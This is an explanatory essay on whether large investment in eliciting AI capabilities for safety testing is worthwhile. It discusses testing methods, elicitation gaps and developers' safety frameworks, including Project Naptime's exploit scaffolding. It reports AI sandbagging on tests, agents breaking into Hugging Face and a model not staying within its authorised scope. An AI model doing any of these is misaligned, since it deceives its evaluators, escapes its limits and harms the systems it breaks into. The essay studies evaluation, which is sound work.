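# Arguments for and against large investment in capability elicitation for AI safety

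## What capability elicitation is

Capability elicitation is the effort to get an AI model to perform as well as it can on a task, so that its score reflects its ability. Testers word the instructions more carefully, give the model tools, let it run longer or train it further. They do this especially when testing whether a model could do something dangerous, because a model can fail a test for reasons largely unrelated to its ability.

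The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test shows a model doing and what it could do with more or better effort. In 2024 METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on 77 tasks in programming, cybersecurity, machine learning and research. It then picked ten failed attempts in which the model had suddenly jumped to a conclusion that its earlier reasoning didn't support. METR wound each attempt back to the jump, had the model generate several candidates for its next action, and continued from the first candidate without the mistake. Four of the ten attempts then succeeded, although the model had been taught nothing new. The correction took no special insight, since GPT-4-Turbo, a weaker model, spotted the unsupported jump in all 20 cases that METR showed it. Ten attempts is a tiny sample, and METR drew them from tasks where it expected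 fixable mistakes, so the result can't be generalised to other failures. But in those four attempts, the original failure understated what the model could do.

### Capability and propensity

A capability is something a model can do, and a propensity is something it tends to do. Testers observe only behaviour, which depends on both. On one of the easiest tasks in the same evaluation, GPT-4o had to recover an unknown word from its hash, a fixed-length code that a standard formula computes from any text. The model wrote a search program, made a single attempt and submitted "fence", a random guess. METR classified this as abruptly giving up, which is a propensity. That classification does not establish whether the model was capable of finishing the task.

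*Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* (2025), from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a starker case. The institute gave nine models 71 hacking puzzles, with ten attempts at each. One model failed to engage with the puzzle in at least 30% of its attempts, mostly because it kept entering an apology into the tool for submitting answers. The institute concluded that it could not comment on whether the model could solve puzzles it had never tried. It did not go on to remove the refusals, so it is unknown how much the score would have risen without them.

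The line between skill and tendency is hard to draw exactly. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a paper from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, acknowledges this and uses a practical definition. It defines a capability as an upper limit on the score that particular models will reach on some measure of risk in a particular setting.

A capability is therefore an upper bound, a claim that the model can do no more than a given level, while a lower bound is a claim that it can do at least that much. Passing a test establishes a lower bound, but failing one establishes an upper bound only if there is reason to think a model with the ability would have passed. That depends on the detection rate, the probability that a test reveals a dangerous ability in a model that has it.

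### The four steps of a capability evaluation

Redwood Research divides a capability evaluation into four steps. First, the developer specifies a risk metric, the harmful outcome it wants to put an upper bound on. It then builds a proxy task that resembles the dangerous activity or contains easier parts of it. Next, it elicits the best performance it can from the model on the proxy task. Finally, it extrapolates from that performance to the risk.

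METR's late 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model, roughly follows this course. One outcome that concerned METR was AI systems speeding up AI researchers more than tenfold. This can't be tested directly, so as a proxy METR used 170 tasks, mostly in software, for which it had estimates of how long a skilled person takes. To elicit the model's capabilities, METR used its own agent software and allowed the model more text per attempt than in any of its earlier evaluations. It also tried two alternative set-ups, which seemed to do worse. METR estimated that the model had a 50% chance of succeeding at tasks that take a person about 2 hours 40 minutes.

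METR then projected the trend in OpenAI's models forward to a pessimistic figure of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. It judged that this would still fall short of a tenfold speed-up, partly because agents had so far done worse in messy real settings than on its tasks. A mistake in elicitation would affect both the projection and this judgement, since the projection starts from the measured figure.

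These numbers matter most when someone has set a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards, restricted release or a halt.

Redwood Research also distinguishes two purposes of elicitation. In human-bounding elicitation, testers stand in for people who might misuse the model, so they need to be at least as good at eliciting its capabilities as those people. Redwood gives the example of a team of 100 full-time contractors, which would probably outnumber and be more skilled than the lone terrorists it stands in for, but could not match the combined efforts of everyone who experiments with openly available models. Generalisation-bounding elicitation guards against the model behaving differently in use than in testing. The main worry is sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance in a test, either by the model's own choice or because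 someone trained or told it to. To sandbag by its own choice, a model needs some evaluation awareness, meaning that it recognises it is being tested.

### The methods, from cheap to expensive

Prompting requires the fewest resources of any elicitation method. The tester rewrites the instructions so that the model plans ahead, breaks the task into parts or reasons step by step. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists prompts of this kind first among its techniques. The tester can also prompt a "helpful-only" version of the model, which the developer has trained to comply with requests, including dangerous ones. Redwood Research calls this convenient because the same version can be used in many different tests.

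Scaffolding, which takes more work, is software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a way of working through long tasks. METR's scaffold for GPT-4o was a simple loop that sent the model a transcript of everything so far, extracted the next action from the reply, carried it out, added the result to the transcript and repeated. When the transcript grew too long for the model to read at once, the program cut the middle and kept the task instructions, the first few actions and the latest ones. More elaborate scaffolds generate many answers and choose the best, or have several copies of the model criticise one another's output.

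Small gaps in a model's tools can distort its score. In Transluce's *Analyzing long agent transcripts* (2025), GPT-4o solved 68.6% of the tasks in InterCode, a benchmark that evaluators use to gauge cyber risk. It solved 78% after the researchers installed software packages that it had been trying to use, with no other changes.

Testers can also raise the token budget, which is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) a model may read and write during one attempt. The budget serves as a measure of computing effort at test time. In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), the budgets were 8 million tokens for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, 16 million for OpenAI's GPT-5, and 32 million for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, though the gains beyond 5 million were modest for the last of these. To check whether a budget was big enough, METR plots the score an agent would have had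 at every smaller budget, counting unfinished attempts as failures. If the curve has flattened, more tokens would probably not help much. A sudden rise at the end is a warning sign, because an agent that is running out of tokens may submit a batch of answers in a hurry.

The remaining methods change the model itself. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a narrower set of examples or tasks. In supervised fine-tuning, people write demonstrations of the task done well and the model learns to imitate them. Redwood Research expects a handful of examples to remove a simple habit such as refusing. But demonstrations of hard tasks are expensive, and people may demonstrate the wrong strategy. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts, so a model that copied the experts might well do worse.

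Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations. The model attempts the task many times, and training strengthens the behavior that scored well, so the model can find strategies no person would have thought to show it. But the tester needs a reliable way to score the attempts, and the search may miss good strategies when the range of possible ones is very wide.

Companies use the same methods to improve their products, and an attacker could use them too. Work on these methods is therefore dual-use, meaning useful both for protection and for causing harm or speeding up AI development.

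### METR's 2024 guidelines

In March 2024, METR published guidelines that combine these methods into a procedure. The procedure was meant to produce a score reflecting what a model could do with a plausible amount of further improvement, without the tester having to make all of those improvements first.

The tester first fine-tunes the model to follow instructions and use tools, gives it the best scaffolding available, and, if there are several versions, picks the one that scores highest. The tester then studies the agent's failures on a development set of tasks and repeatedly tries to fix them. A separate test set is kept aside until the end and used to score the agent. Beth Barnes, METR's co-founder, explained the reason to the podcast host Daniel Filan in *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*. A prompt that helps across a wide range of tasks can fairly count as part of the agent, because anyone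 could leave it switched on. Help that fits one particular task is more suspect, since the tester may have done the thinking for the agent. Scoring the agent on new tasks guards against that.

METR's central idea is to sort failures by how easily someone could fix them. A spurious failure is unrelated to the underlying ability, and a small fix that would work on almost any task removes it. One of METR's examples is a bug in the agent software that cuts off part of the task instructions. Ethical refusals also count as spurious. The tester must address all spurious failures, even on the test set, by fixing the fault and rerunning the task, correcting the single mistake and letting the attempt continue, or counting the attempt as a success.

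A real failure is one with no obvious fix, such as the model reasoning wrongly about a tricky technical concept. The tester tries in good faith to remove such failures through training or engineering on the development set, and counts any that appear on the test set as failures.

METR calls a failure a "tradeoff" when it is easy to fix on the current task but the fix may cause problems on others. For example, an agent might check each step of its reasoning so carefully that it runs out of tokens. Telling it to hurry would fix that attempt but might make it do worse on other tasks. The tester can either correct the problem wherever it appears, as with a spurious failure, or find a reasonable remedy on the development set and count any failures that remain on the test set against the model.

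The tester can stop working on the development set once no spurious failures remain and every major type of failure has been addressed. The tester can also stop after addressing the five biggest causes of failure, if new causes keep appearing as the old ones are resolved.

Much therefore depends on who sorts the failures and how honestly they do it. METR's rule of thumb is that a bad habit is spurious if an attentive person without special expertise could spot and correct it, and if it keeps recurring in the same direction. For example, always underestimating the difficulty of tasks is a spurious failure, but misjudging how many tokens a plan will use, sometimes too high and sometimes too low, is a real one. When METR applied the scheme to 152 of GPT-4o's failed attempts, it classed 78 as spurious, 68 as real and 6 as tradeoffs. These are judgements about what someone could fix, and METR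 tested a fix on only ten attempts.

The guidelines also include ways to check the quality of the elicitation. A much higher score on the development set than on the test set suggests that the agent is overfitted to the development tasks. Low scores on easy tasks point to poor elicitation. METR also suggests testing the procedure on a "password-locked" model, one trained to perform worse unless given a password, to see whether the procedure recovers the hidden ability.

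At the end, the testers write up why each imperfect attempt failed. They also declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that any safety margin (an allowance added to the measured capability to cover what the test may have missed) is large enough. The first declaration requires only that the testers know of no approach that would predictably bring large gains within a week. METR grants in a footnote that another team might try a hundred strategies and find one that does.

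METR described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". It had not yet run a full evaluation in this way, and it had no experimental evidence that the three kinds of failure are natural groupings. METR still used parts of the procedure in later work. When it evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it again read through failed attempts, identified seven problematic tasks and recalculated the result without them. Its confidence that it had missed no easy improvement rested partly on OpenAI's statement that the company had shared any technique known to raise performance drastically. METR did not verify that statement.

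### What the money would buy

Money for capability testing can go toward running more tests, building harder tests, or improving elicitation methodology, which is the general knowledge of how to elicit capabilities and how to tell whether the elicitation was good enough.

Running tests means applying an existing procedure to more models, with more attempts at each task. UK AISI's hacking study used 6,390 attempts. Building tests means writing new tasks and checking that they work, as METR did when it renewed its task pool for *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). Barnes told Filan that building tests gets harder as the required expertise gets scarcer, because only the best machine-learning engineers can check tasks that only they can do.

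Methodology concerns what the tester does with the tasks. Barnes made a similar distinction when she said that a benchmark is usually just a data set, whereas METR thinks of an evaluation as more like a protocol. UK AISI's elicitation checklist is an example of methodology. One team spent about two months standardising how the institute's researchers set baselines, run pilot studies, fix glaring failures and record what did not work. The subject is distinct enough that NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document for AI testing, leaves the design of scaffolding to other texts, including an example protocol by METR.

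The categories overlap. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined the records of 13 models on a customer-service benchmark and found faults in 25 of its 50 tasks. They wrote a rubric for what counts as a wrongly marked attempt, had language models apply it to the records, and checked the verdicts by hand. Repairing the faulty tasks is test-building, but the way they found the faults is a contribution to methodology because it would work on other benchmarks too.

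The dispute over large investment is about how much to spend on research into elicitation methods. A person can favour more and harder tests but doubt that this research deserves much money, or support the research without favouring more or harder tests.

It is less clear how much investment would count as large. A standing group of a dozen researchers would be large compared with one team's two months of work at UK AISI, but small compared with the cost of training a leading model. One could also measure the investment as a share of all AI safety spending and consider which other research would lose funding. Or one could base it on the threat, by hiring testers who match the people likely to misuse the model. The amount would then depend on whether those people are a few lone attackers or a well-funded state.

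## The argument that release decisions need elicited capability data

The main case for spending heavily on elicitation methods starts from the decision to release a model. Before a release, a developer has to decide how strong the safeguards should be, who may use the model and whether to release it at all. It should choose differently for a model that could help someone build a weapon than for one that couldn't. Laid out in full, the argument has four premises:

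Premise 1: Developers and regulators intend decisions about release and safeguards to depend on what a model can do.

Premise 2: Tests with weak elicitation understate what a model can do.

Premise 3: Better elicitation methodology reduces that error.

Premise 4: The people who make the decisions act on the result.

Conclusion: Better elicitation methodology leads to better decisions, so it is worth paying for.

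The argument fails if any premise is false. For example, a more accurate score is no use to a company that would release the model anyway. Experiments can check premises 2 and 3, which are about testing. Premises 1 and 4 are about what companies and governments have promised to do, and whether they do it.

### What developers have promised

The clearest support for Premise 1 is OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy under which the company tests its models for capabilities that could cause severe harm. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and sets a High and a Critical threshold for each. In cybersecurity, for example, a model reaches High if it can automate an entire attack on a reasonably well-defended target, and Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical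 systems without human help. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model at High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model reaches Critical, the company promises to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would be good enough.

OpenAI writes that its "capability elicitation efforts are designed to detect the threshold levels of capability." The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes another passage, in which the company treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound, so a single low score shouldn't settle whether a model has reached a threshold. For sandbagging, OpenAI says it can either find an elicitation approach that overcomes the problem or assume a conservative upper bound on the model's true capability.

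OpenAI explained in the same document that it had until then been confident its models were safe to deploy because of their limitations. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, call this an inability argument, meaning that the model is safe because it can't do the dangerous thing. Such an argument is only as good as the elicitation behind it. The alternative is a control argument, which holds that safeguards would prevent harm even if the model had the ability. This relies less on a low score, but the developer still needs to know which capabilities the safeguards must guard against.

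An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* similarly tied release to capability. It allowed the company to deploy a model under its existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away from the existing Capability Thresholds". A model that had passed a threshold needed stronger safeguards before release.

The testing did not always meet the policy's requirements. Anthropic's public log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026) includes an October 2024 review of the company's first year under the policy. Some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or choosing the best of many generated answers. In one area, the tests were not designed to establish the safety margin that the policy called for, which was meant to cover a sixfold increase in scale. Anthropic said its techniques couldn't predict that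 margin with confidence. One round of evaluations was three days late because the teams were still refining their elicitation, and the company responded by lengthening the interval between rounds from three months to six. Anthropic judged the risk of substantial under-elicitation to be low, but this was an assessment of its own work.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.0, which Anthropic (2026) describes as a voluntary framework, kept capability thresholds and introduced Risk Reports that quantify the combined risk from all the company's deployed models. In April the company clarified that its threshold for AI research means doubling the overall pace of AI progress, not just researchers' productivity. In May it revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. So premise 1 still holds for Anthropic, although a capability score now seems to be one input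 into a broader estimate of risk.

Stelling and colleagues report that Google DeepMind recommends a degree of security for each of its Critical Capability Levels and gives its reasons. The company is less definite about safeguards against misuse, listing measures that its response "may include" once a model crosses the relevant level.

Governments have begun to build on these documents. A developer can show that it complies with the EU's AI Act by signing the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified risk management criteria. California requires large developers to publish their frameworks and sets fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what would count as a violation is legally unclear. OpenAI (2026) has since published a separate governance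 framework to explain how its practices fit both sets of rules, with the Preparedness Framework still as the foundation.

### How the frameworks score on elicitation

In December 2025 Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion was whether a developer justified that its elicitation was thorough enough to match what people misusing the model might do. OpenAI scored 90% for setting out several elicitation strategies with nuance and expertise. Anthropic and Microsoft scored 75% because they acknowledged the need to match realistic attackers and listed some methods, but gave no numbers. Five of the twelve developers scored zero.

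These scores measure written commitments. A developer may test more or less thoroughly than its framework suggests, and Anthropic's score predates the 2026 rewrite. Still, the leading companies, at least, scored well on elicitation compared with most other criteria. The median framework scored 18% overall. Eight of the twelve developers scored 10% or less for stating their capability thresholds in quantitative terms. They wrote of "meaningful uplift", for example, without specifying how much help to an attacker would be meaningful. No developer scored above 50% for a clear policy of halting development when safeguards fall short.

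If a company hasn't decided what capability score would worry it, a more accurate score may not change what it does. Ten of the twelve companies did score at least 50% for setting out how they decide whether to develop or deploy a model. But a funder who looked only at these results might reasonably pay for clearer thresholds before paying for better elicitation.

The five zeros are also ambiguous evidence for investing in elicitation research, because they show that these developers have not written down even what their competitors already have. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company adopting the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Copying OpenAI's approach to elicitation would be much cheaper than inventing a better one, and would probably help these five developers more.

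### Open Philanthropy's case for better evaluations

In early 2025 Open Philanthropy, a philanthropic funder, argued that capability evaluations were not on track to play the role people expected of them. Its reasoning begins with if-then commitments, in which a developer agrees to take a burdensome step, such as pausing training, if its models reach a capability threshold. People who disagree about the future of AI can still agree on such a commitment. Someone who expects slow progress thinks models won't reach the threshold for years, so accepting the commitment seems to mean giving up little. But the approach only works if people can tell when a model has reached the threshold.

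Open Philanthropy thought the science was too immature for that. The available tests were too easy or too remote from catastrophic risks, and outside evaluators had trouble getting access to models. Researchers also didn't understand how much post-training enhancements (fine-tuning, scaffolding, tools and better prompts) would improve performance. Without that knowledge, an evaluation shows roughly what a model can do with today's methods, but gives little idea of what the same model could do next year.

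Several of the questions that the funder, Open Philanthropy, wanted answered are about elicitation methodology. It asked how much each further investment in prompting, scaffolding or fine-tuning improves performance, and how this varies between models. It also asked how to measure the human effort that goes into an evaluation, and whether supervised fine-tuning reliably overcomes weak elicitation and sandbagging. It wanted to establish reliable upper bounds on what AI agents could do within a given budget. It also wanted tests that could "rule in" a danger, so that a high score would be compelling evidence that a model could cause serious harm.

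The document is a call for research proposals, with typical grants of $0.2 million to $5 million. It explains why the funder was worried but doesn't measure how wrong existing evaluations were. It does offer some evidence that funded research gets used, since British and American government institutes had already used benchmarks from an earlier funding round to test Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. This doesn't show whether either company did anything differently as a result.

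### What a better test is worth

Suppose, as an invented example, that a new model has a 20% chance of having a dangerous ability. If it does, releasing it without restrictions would cause 100 units of harm. Restricting the release would cause a loss of 10 units whether or not the model is dangerous, because the restrictions would also affect people with harmless uses for it. Without a test, the expected harm from unrestricted release is 20 units, so the developer should restrict the model and accept the loss of 10.

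Suppose the developer also has a test that never raises a false alarm but detects only 50% of dangerous models. Out of 100 models like this one, 20 are dangerous, and the test catches 10 of them. The other 10 are among the 90 models that get a clean result, so 11% of those 90 are dangerous. Releasing a model after a clean result then carries an average loss of 11, which is still more than the loss of 10 from restricting it. The test has no value here because the developer restricts the model whatever the result.

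With a detection rate of 90%, the test catches 18 of the 20 dangerous models. Only 2 of the 82 models with a clean result are dangerous (2.4%), so releasing after a clean result now makes sense. Averaged over all 100 models, the loss is 1.8 from restricting the 18 and 2 from the harm done by the 2 the test misses. The expected loss falls from 10 to 3.8, so the test is worth 6.2.

To put this generally, let p be the initial chance that the model is dangerous, L the harm from releasing a dangerous model, C the cost of restriction and d the detection rate. After a clean result, the chance that the model is dangerous is

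p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

The developer should release the model when this chance, multiplied by L, is less than C. Setting the two equal and solving for d gives the break-even detection rate:

d = (pL − C) / (p(L − C))

With the figures above, that is 10/18, or about 56%. Above this point, the test is worth pd(L − C) − (pL − C), or 18d − 10 here.

| Detection rate | Chance of danger after a clean result | Best choice after a clean result | Expected loss | Value of the test |
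|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11.1% | Restrict | 10 | 0 |
| 56% | 10% | Either | 10 | 0 |
| 75% | 5.9% | Release | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| 90% | 2.4% | Release | 3.8 | 6.2 |
| 100% | 0% | Release | 2 | 8 |

In this example, raising the detection rate from 30% to 50% would achieve nothing, while raising it from 50% to 90% would achieve a great deal. Elicitation could therefore improve steadily for years without affecting any decision, and then suddenly start to matter. The value of the research depends on where current methods stand relative to the break-even point, which is hard to know when nobody has measured the detection rate.

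The break-even point also rises with the stakes. If the harm were 1,000 instead of 100, the test would need a detection rate of about 96% before a clean result could justify unrestricted release. A perfect test would still be worth only 8, because the developer restricts by default. In this version of the example, the test's whole benefit comes from letting the developer release harmless models it would otherwise restrict, which might surprise people who support elicitation research as a way to prevent catastrophes.

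If commercial pressure instead makes unrestricted release the default, the expected loss without a test is 20. Even the test with a 50% detection rate would reduce it to 11, provided the developer restricted the models that failed. So a weak test that is worthless to a cautious developer can be valuable to an incautious one. However, an incautious developer may be less willing to act on a bad result.

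Finally, the developer has to know roughly how good its test is. Suppose a cautious developer believes the detection rate is 90% when it is 50%. It releases models after clean results and has an expected loss of 11, which is worse than if it had never tested them. A reliable check on the quality of the elicitation would prevent this mistake.

Premise 4 matters because the value of a test is multiplied by the probability that its result will determine the decision. If that probability is one in ten, and the developer otherwise does what it would have done without a test, the value of the 90% test falls from 6.2 to 0.62.

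### The objection that results don't change decisions

Some people who worry about human extinction from AI think tests by outsiders have almost no chance of changing a release decision. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, says its strategy assumes that regulations will require independent audits, and will require action when an audit finds something concerning. Critics object that no such regulations exist, and argue that no external evaluation has ever led anyone to block, delay or constrain a model before its release. They think evaluations will be worth little until governments ban dangerous capabilities, and that meanwhile evaluations draw money and attention away from campaigning for a ban.

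The critics also think that evaluations put the burden of proof in the wrong place. Leading AI researchers warned in 2023 that the technology could cause human extinction, and they disagree widely about how likely this is and how to prevent it. Given this uncertainty, the critics argue, developers should have to show that their work won't kill everyone before they continue it. Under external evaluation, developers instead continue by default, and non-profits and government agencies have to show that a particular model is dangerous. UK AISI states that its evaluations are not comprehensive and that it doesn't aim to declare any system safe.

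Accurate reassurance can also mislead. If an evaluator tells a minister that a model can't yet cause a particular catastrophe, the minister may become less concerned about AI, when a fuller understanding would have made them more concerned.

The critics' third complaint is that evaluators depend on the companies they evaluate. Developers decide whether and when an outside group gets access to a model, and what it may disclose. Beth Barnes of METR once told an interviewer that she wouldn't describe anything METR had done by then as meaningful oversight. Among other constraints, METR had worked under non-disclosure agreements and had no formal authorisation to alert anyone if it found something concerning. Many senior evaluators have also worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and may hope to work for such companies again.

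Critics of this kind would rather spend the money on direct advocacy. Alfour (2026) argues in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* that most of the public and most policymakers have never heard of the extinction risk. If he is right, telling them about it may do more than another technical report.

### Replies to the objection

The EU, South Korea, California and New York have all passed AI laws, and the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice calls for external evaluations of models that pose systemic risks. The claim that there are no relevant regulations is therefore too strong. But the critics have a point that these rules require little. California's fines, for example, apply when a company breaks a framework that it wrote itself.

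Defenders of evaluations also argue that a law requiring tests is difficult to pass when nobody knows how to run them, so organisations that already run them make such a law easier to write and enforce. One defender draws a comparison with the US Food and Drug Administration, which in 1962 gained the power to make drug companies prove that their products were safe and effective. Public outcry over a disaster motivated lawmakers, but earlier regulation had laid the groundwork. This is a fair argument for developing tests before the law requires them, but a weaker one for expecting the tests to bring about the law, since lawmakers needed a disaster to act on drugs.

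The burden-of-proof objection may strengthen the case for elicitation research. If a government required developers to prove that their models were safe, a developer that could not show its safeguards were sufficient would have to show that its model lacked the dangerous ability. This would take far better elicitation than a search for obvious danger signs. In the worked example, reversing the burden of proof makes restriction the default, and under that default a test with a 50% detection rate is useless but one with a 90% detection rate is valuable. Someone who thinks no test could ever be good enough would instead favour stopping development.

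The complaint about staff moving between companies and evaluators is less persuasive. AI safety is a small field, and few people outside it understand the work. Financial regulators hire from Wall Street for the same reason. It seems better to judge evaluators by what they publish and what they leave out than by where they used to work. Critics reply that outsiders can't see what an evaluator leaves out, so outsiders have to rely on indirect evidence such as career histories. That's true, but career histories are still weak evidence about any particular evaluation.

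Dependence on access is a more serious problem. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve developers, and none got above 25% for letting third parties vet or contribute to its evaluation protocols. All twelve scored zero for committing to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. Open Philanthropy expected access to become even harder to get as developers tightened security.

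An outside evaluator that can't fine-tune a model, or obtain a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests, can't use some of the strongest elicitation methods, however well it understands them. Some of the money for independent testing might therefore be better spent on secure ways to provide access than on improving the methods. Anthropic took a small step towards independent scrutiny in April 2026 by authorising its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from its board, to request external reviews of its Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. But the Trust is still part of Anthropic's governance, and reviewing a report doesn't necessarily involve testing the model.

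### Release decisions in 2026

Events in 2026 show that capability results can change decisions, though mostly when the developer produced the results itself. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal evaluations and expert judgement.

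Eleven days later, OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI wrote that the evidence about Astra had made it more urgent to strengthen monitoring, alignment and containment throughout training. It gave equal prominence to a July incident in which its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so the evaluations were not the only reason. On 1 September OpenAI classed Astra as its first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get access to the model's full cyber capabilities. The wider release, as GPT-6 Astra, began two days later.

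This is good evidence for premise 4. OpenAI measured a capability, compared it with a threshold it had published more than a year earlier, and withheld part of the model from most users. The case doesn't refute the critics' narrower claim about external tests, because OpenAI ran the evaluations itself. Anthropic also made its own decision to restrict the release of Claude Mythos Preview earlier in the year. The distinction between internal and external tests matters less to funders than the critics suggest, because elicitation methods developed by outsiders can improve a company's internal tests if the company adopts them. But the public then has to trust the company to use them properly.

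OpenAI also warned about the capability before it was sure the model had it. "Cannot rule out" means that OpenAI had not established a low enough upper bound, and it treated this as grounds for caution. Under such a rule, poor elicitation needn't lead to a reckless release if the developer recognises that its elicitation is poor. The risk is that a developer mistakes a weak test for a strong one and rules the capability out.

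Anthropic ran into the same difficulty with its Claude Opus 4.6 model in February. It determined that the model had not crossed its threshold for AI research, but admitted that a crossing was becoming harder to rule out with confidence, and that ruling it out required more subjective judgement than it would like. It therefore supplemented the capability assessment with a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its users' or developers' work, as it had committed to do for every frontier model clearly more capable than the earlier Opus 4.5.

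This complicates Premise 1. When models were weak, a developer could justify releasing one by showing that it couldn't do much harm. As models approach the thresholds, developers can make that argument for fewer releases and must more often rely on safeguards and on evidence about how the model tends to behave. They still need elicitation to distinguish a model at High from one at Critical and choose safeguards to match, but elicitation alone is no longer likely to settle the release decision.

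GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra, shows the limits of using capability data to make release decisions. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the model's October release because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This was a finding about propensity, and even a perfect measurement of the model's maximum capabilities would not have shown whether it would stay within that scope. Capability mattered indirectly, because a more capable model can do more damage when it oversteps its instructions. Even so, the case supports funding tests of behaviour more than it supports funding capability elicitation.

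### How far the promises bind

OpenAI and Anthropic wrote their own rules and can change them. When Anthropic released version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026, it dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it considers this appropriate. A worrying capability result can still persuade Anthropic to pause, but the policy no longer requires it to.

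OpenAI had loosened its rules earlier. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously said it would release nothing above a "medium" risk, but would now consider releasing even a model it judged a critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. Stelling and colleagues found a comparable clause in Anthropic's framework before the rewrite. Under that clause, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer had reached the same capabilities without equivalent protection, on the grounds that Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small.

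That reasoning has some merit, because restricting a second model prevents less harm if anyone can already get the same dangerous help from a rival's model. In the worked example, suppose a rival's release means half of the harm will happen anyway. The harm that the developer can prevent falls from 100 to 50, and the expected cost of unrestricted release falls from 20 to 10. Release is then no worse than restriction, even before anyone has run a test. But every developer can reason this way, and Stelling and colleagues warn that standards could weaken across the industry as a result.

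The value of elicitation research therefore depends heavily on the least cautious developer. If one company releases a dangerous model because it tested the model badly, its competitors have less reason to act on their own, more accurate results. This is a reason to favour research that produces shared methods, which weaker testers could adopt, over research that only improves testing at the companies that already test best. It also means that even very good methods would have a limited effect without rules that apply to every developer.

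## How much the tester's effort changes the result

The argument's second premise is that weak elicitation understates what a model can do. A tester can check this fairly easily by running one model on the same tasks twice, once with little elicitation effort and once with a lot, and comparing the scores. Researchers who have done this have usually found a gap, but its size ranges from almost nothing to almost the full range of possible scores.

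A funder also needs to know what closed the gap. In some cases testers needed a better method, such as new tools or further training, while in others they only had to let the model run longer. If running longer is enough, paying for longer tests will close the gap, and research into elicitation methods will add little.

### Project Naptime

The best-known example concerns hacking and comes from *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024), a set of security tests from Meta. Some of the tests involve buffer overflows, bugs that let a program write more data into a block of memory than fits there and so overwrite the memory next to it. The model reads a short program with such a bug and has to produce an input that exploits it. It scores 0.5 for overwriting the neighbouring memory and 1 for overwriting it with the right value. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo averaged 0.05, and Meta's researchers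 concluded that language models were unlikely to disrupt hacking any time soon.

Two months later Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, objected that the set-up was unrealistically difficult. The model had to read the whole program and reply with a single string, without writing out any reasoning. They repeated the original test and got 0.02, then tried again with Project Naptime, scaffolding they had been developing since 2023. Naptime lets a model look up parts of the code, run Python scripts and use a debugger to see how the program handles a trial input. It also checks automatically whether an exploit works. With up to 16 steps per attempt, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.71 on the first attempt and 1.00 when counting the best of ten.

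The 0.05 is an average that includes half marks, so the improvement is not a rise from 5% of vulnerabilities exploited to 100%. When Glazunov and Brand repeated the original test, GPT-4 Turbo had only partial successes, even with 20 attempts at each bug. Those 20 attempts raised its score only to 0.20, far below what it achieved in one attempt with the tools, so the method mattered much more here than repetition.

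The gain was smaller on a harder set of tests, in which the model had to crash a program by corrupting its memory. GPT-4 Turbo originally scored 0.16. Adding a standard tool that detects such crashes more reliably doubled this to 0.32, with no change in how the model worked. Naptime raised the score to 0.36 at the first attempt and 0.76 over 20 attempts. Glazunov and Brand then noticed that many of the programs had an unintended, much easier way to crash. Once they removed it, Naptime's 20-attempt score fell to 0.55, and its advantage over 20 ordinary attempts shrank by about a third. A faulty test can therefore exaggerate the benefit of elicitation as well as hide it.

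Weaker models got less out of the tools. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.04 on the buffer overflows at its first attempt with Naptime, because using the tools requires completing several steps in a row without a mistake. But adding one sentence to the prompt, telling the model to find and exploit a vulnerability, improved the score of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash from 0.26 to as much as 0.72 over 20 attempts. The original prompt did not state this task.

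Glazunov and Brand showed that a very low score on a dangerous skill can be almost entirely due to the test. They did not think GPT-4 Turbo was a dangerous hacker. These exercises always contain a bug, and the model always has the information it needs to reach it, whereas much of real security research is working out where to look.

### The survey of post-training enhancements

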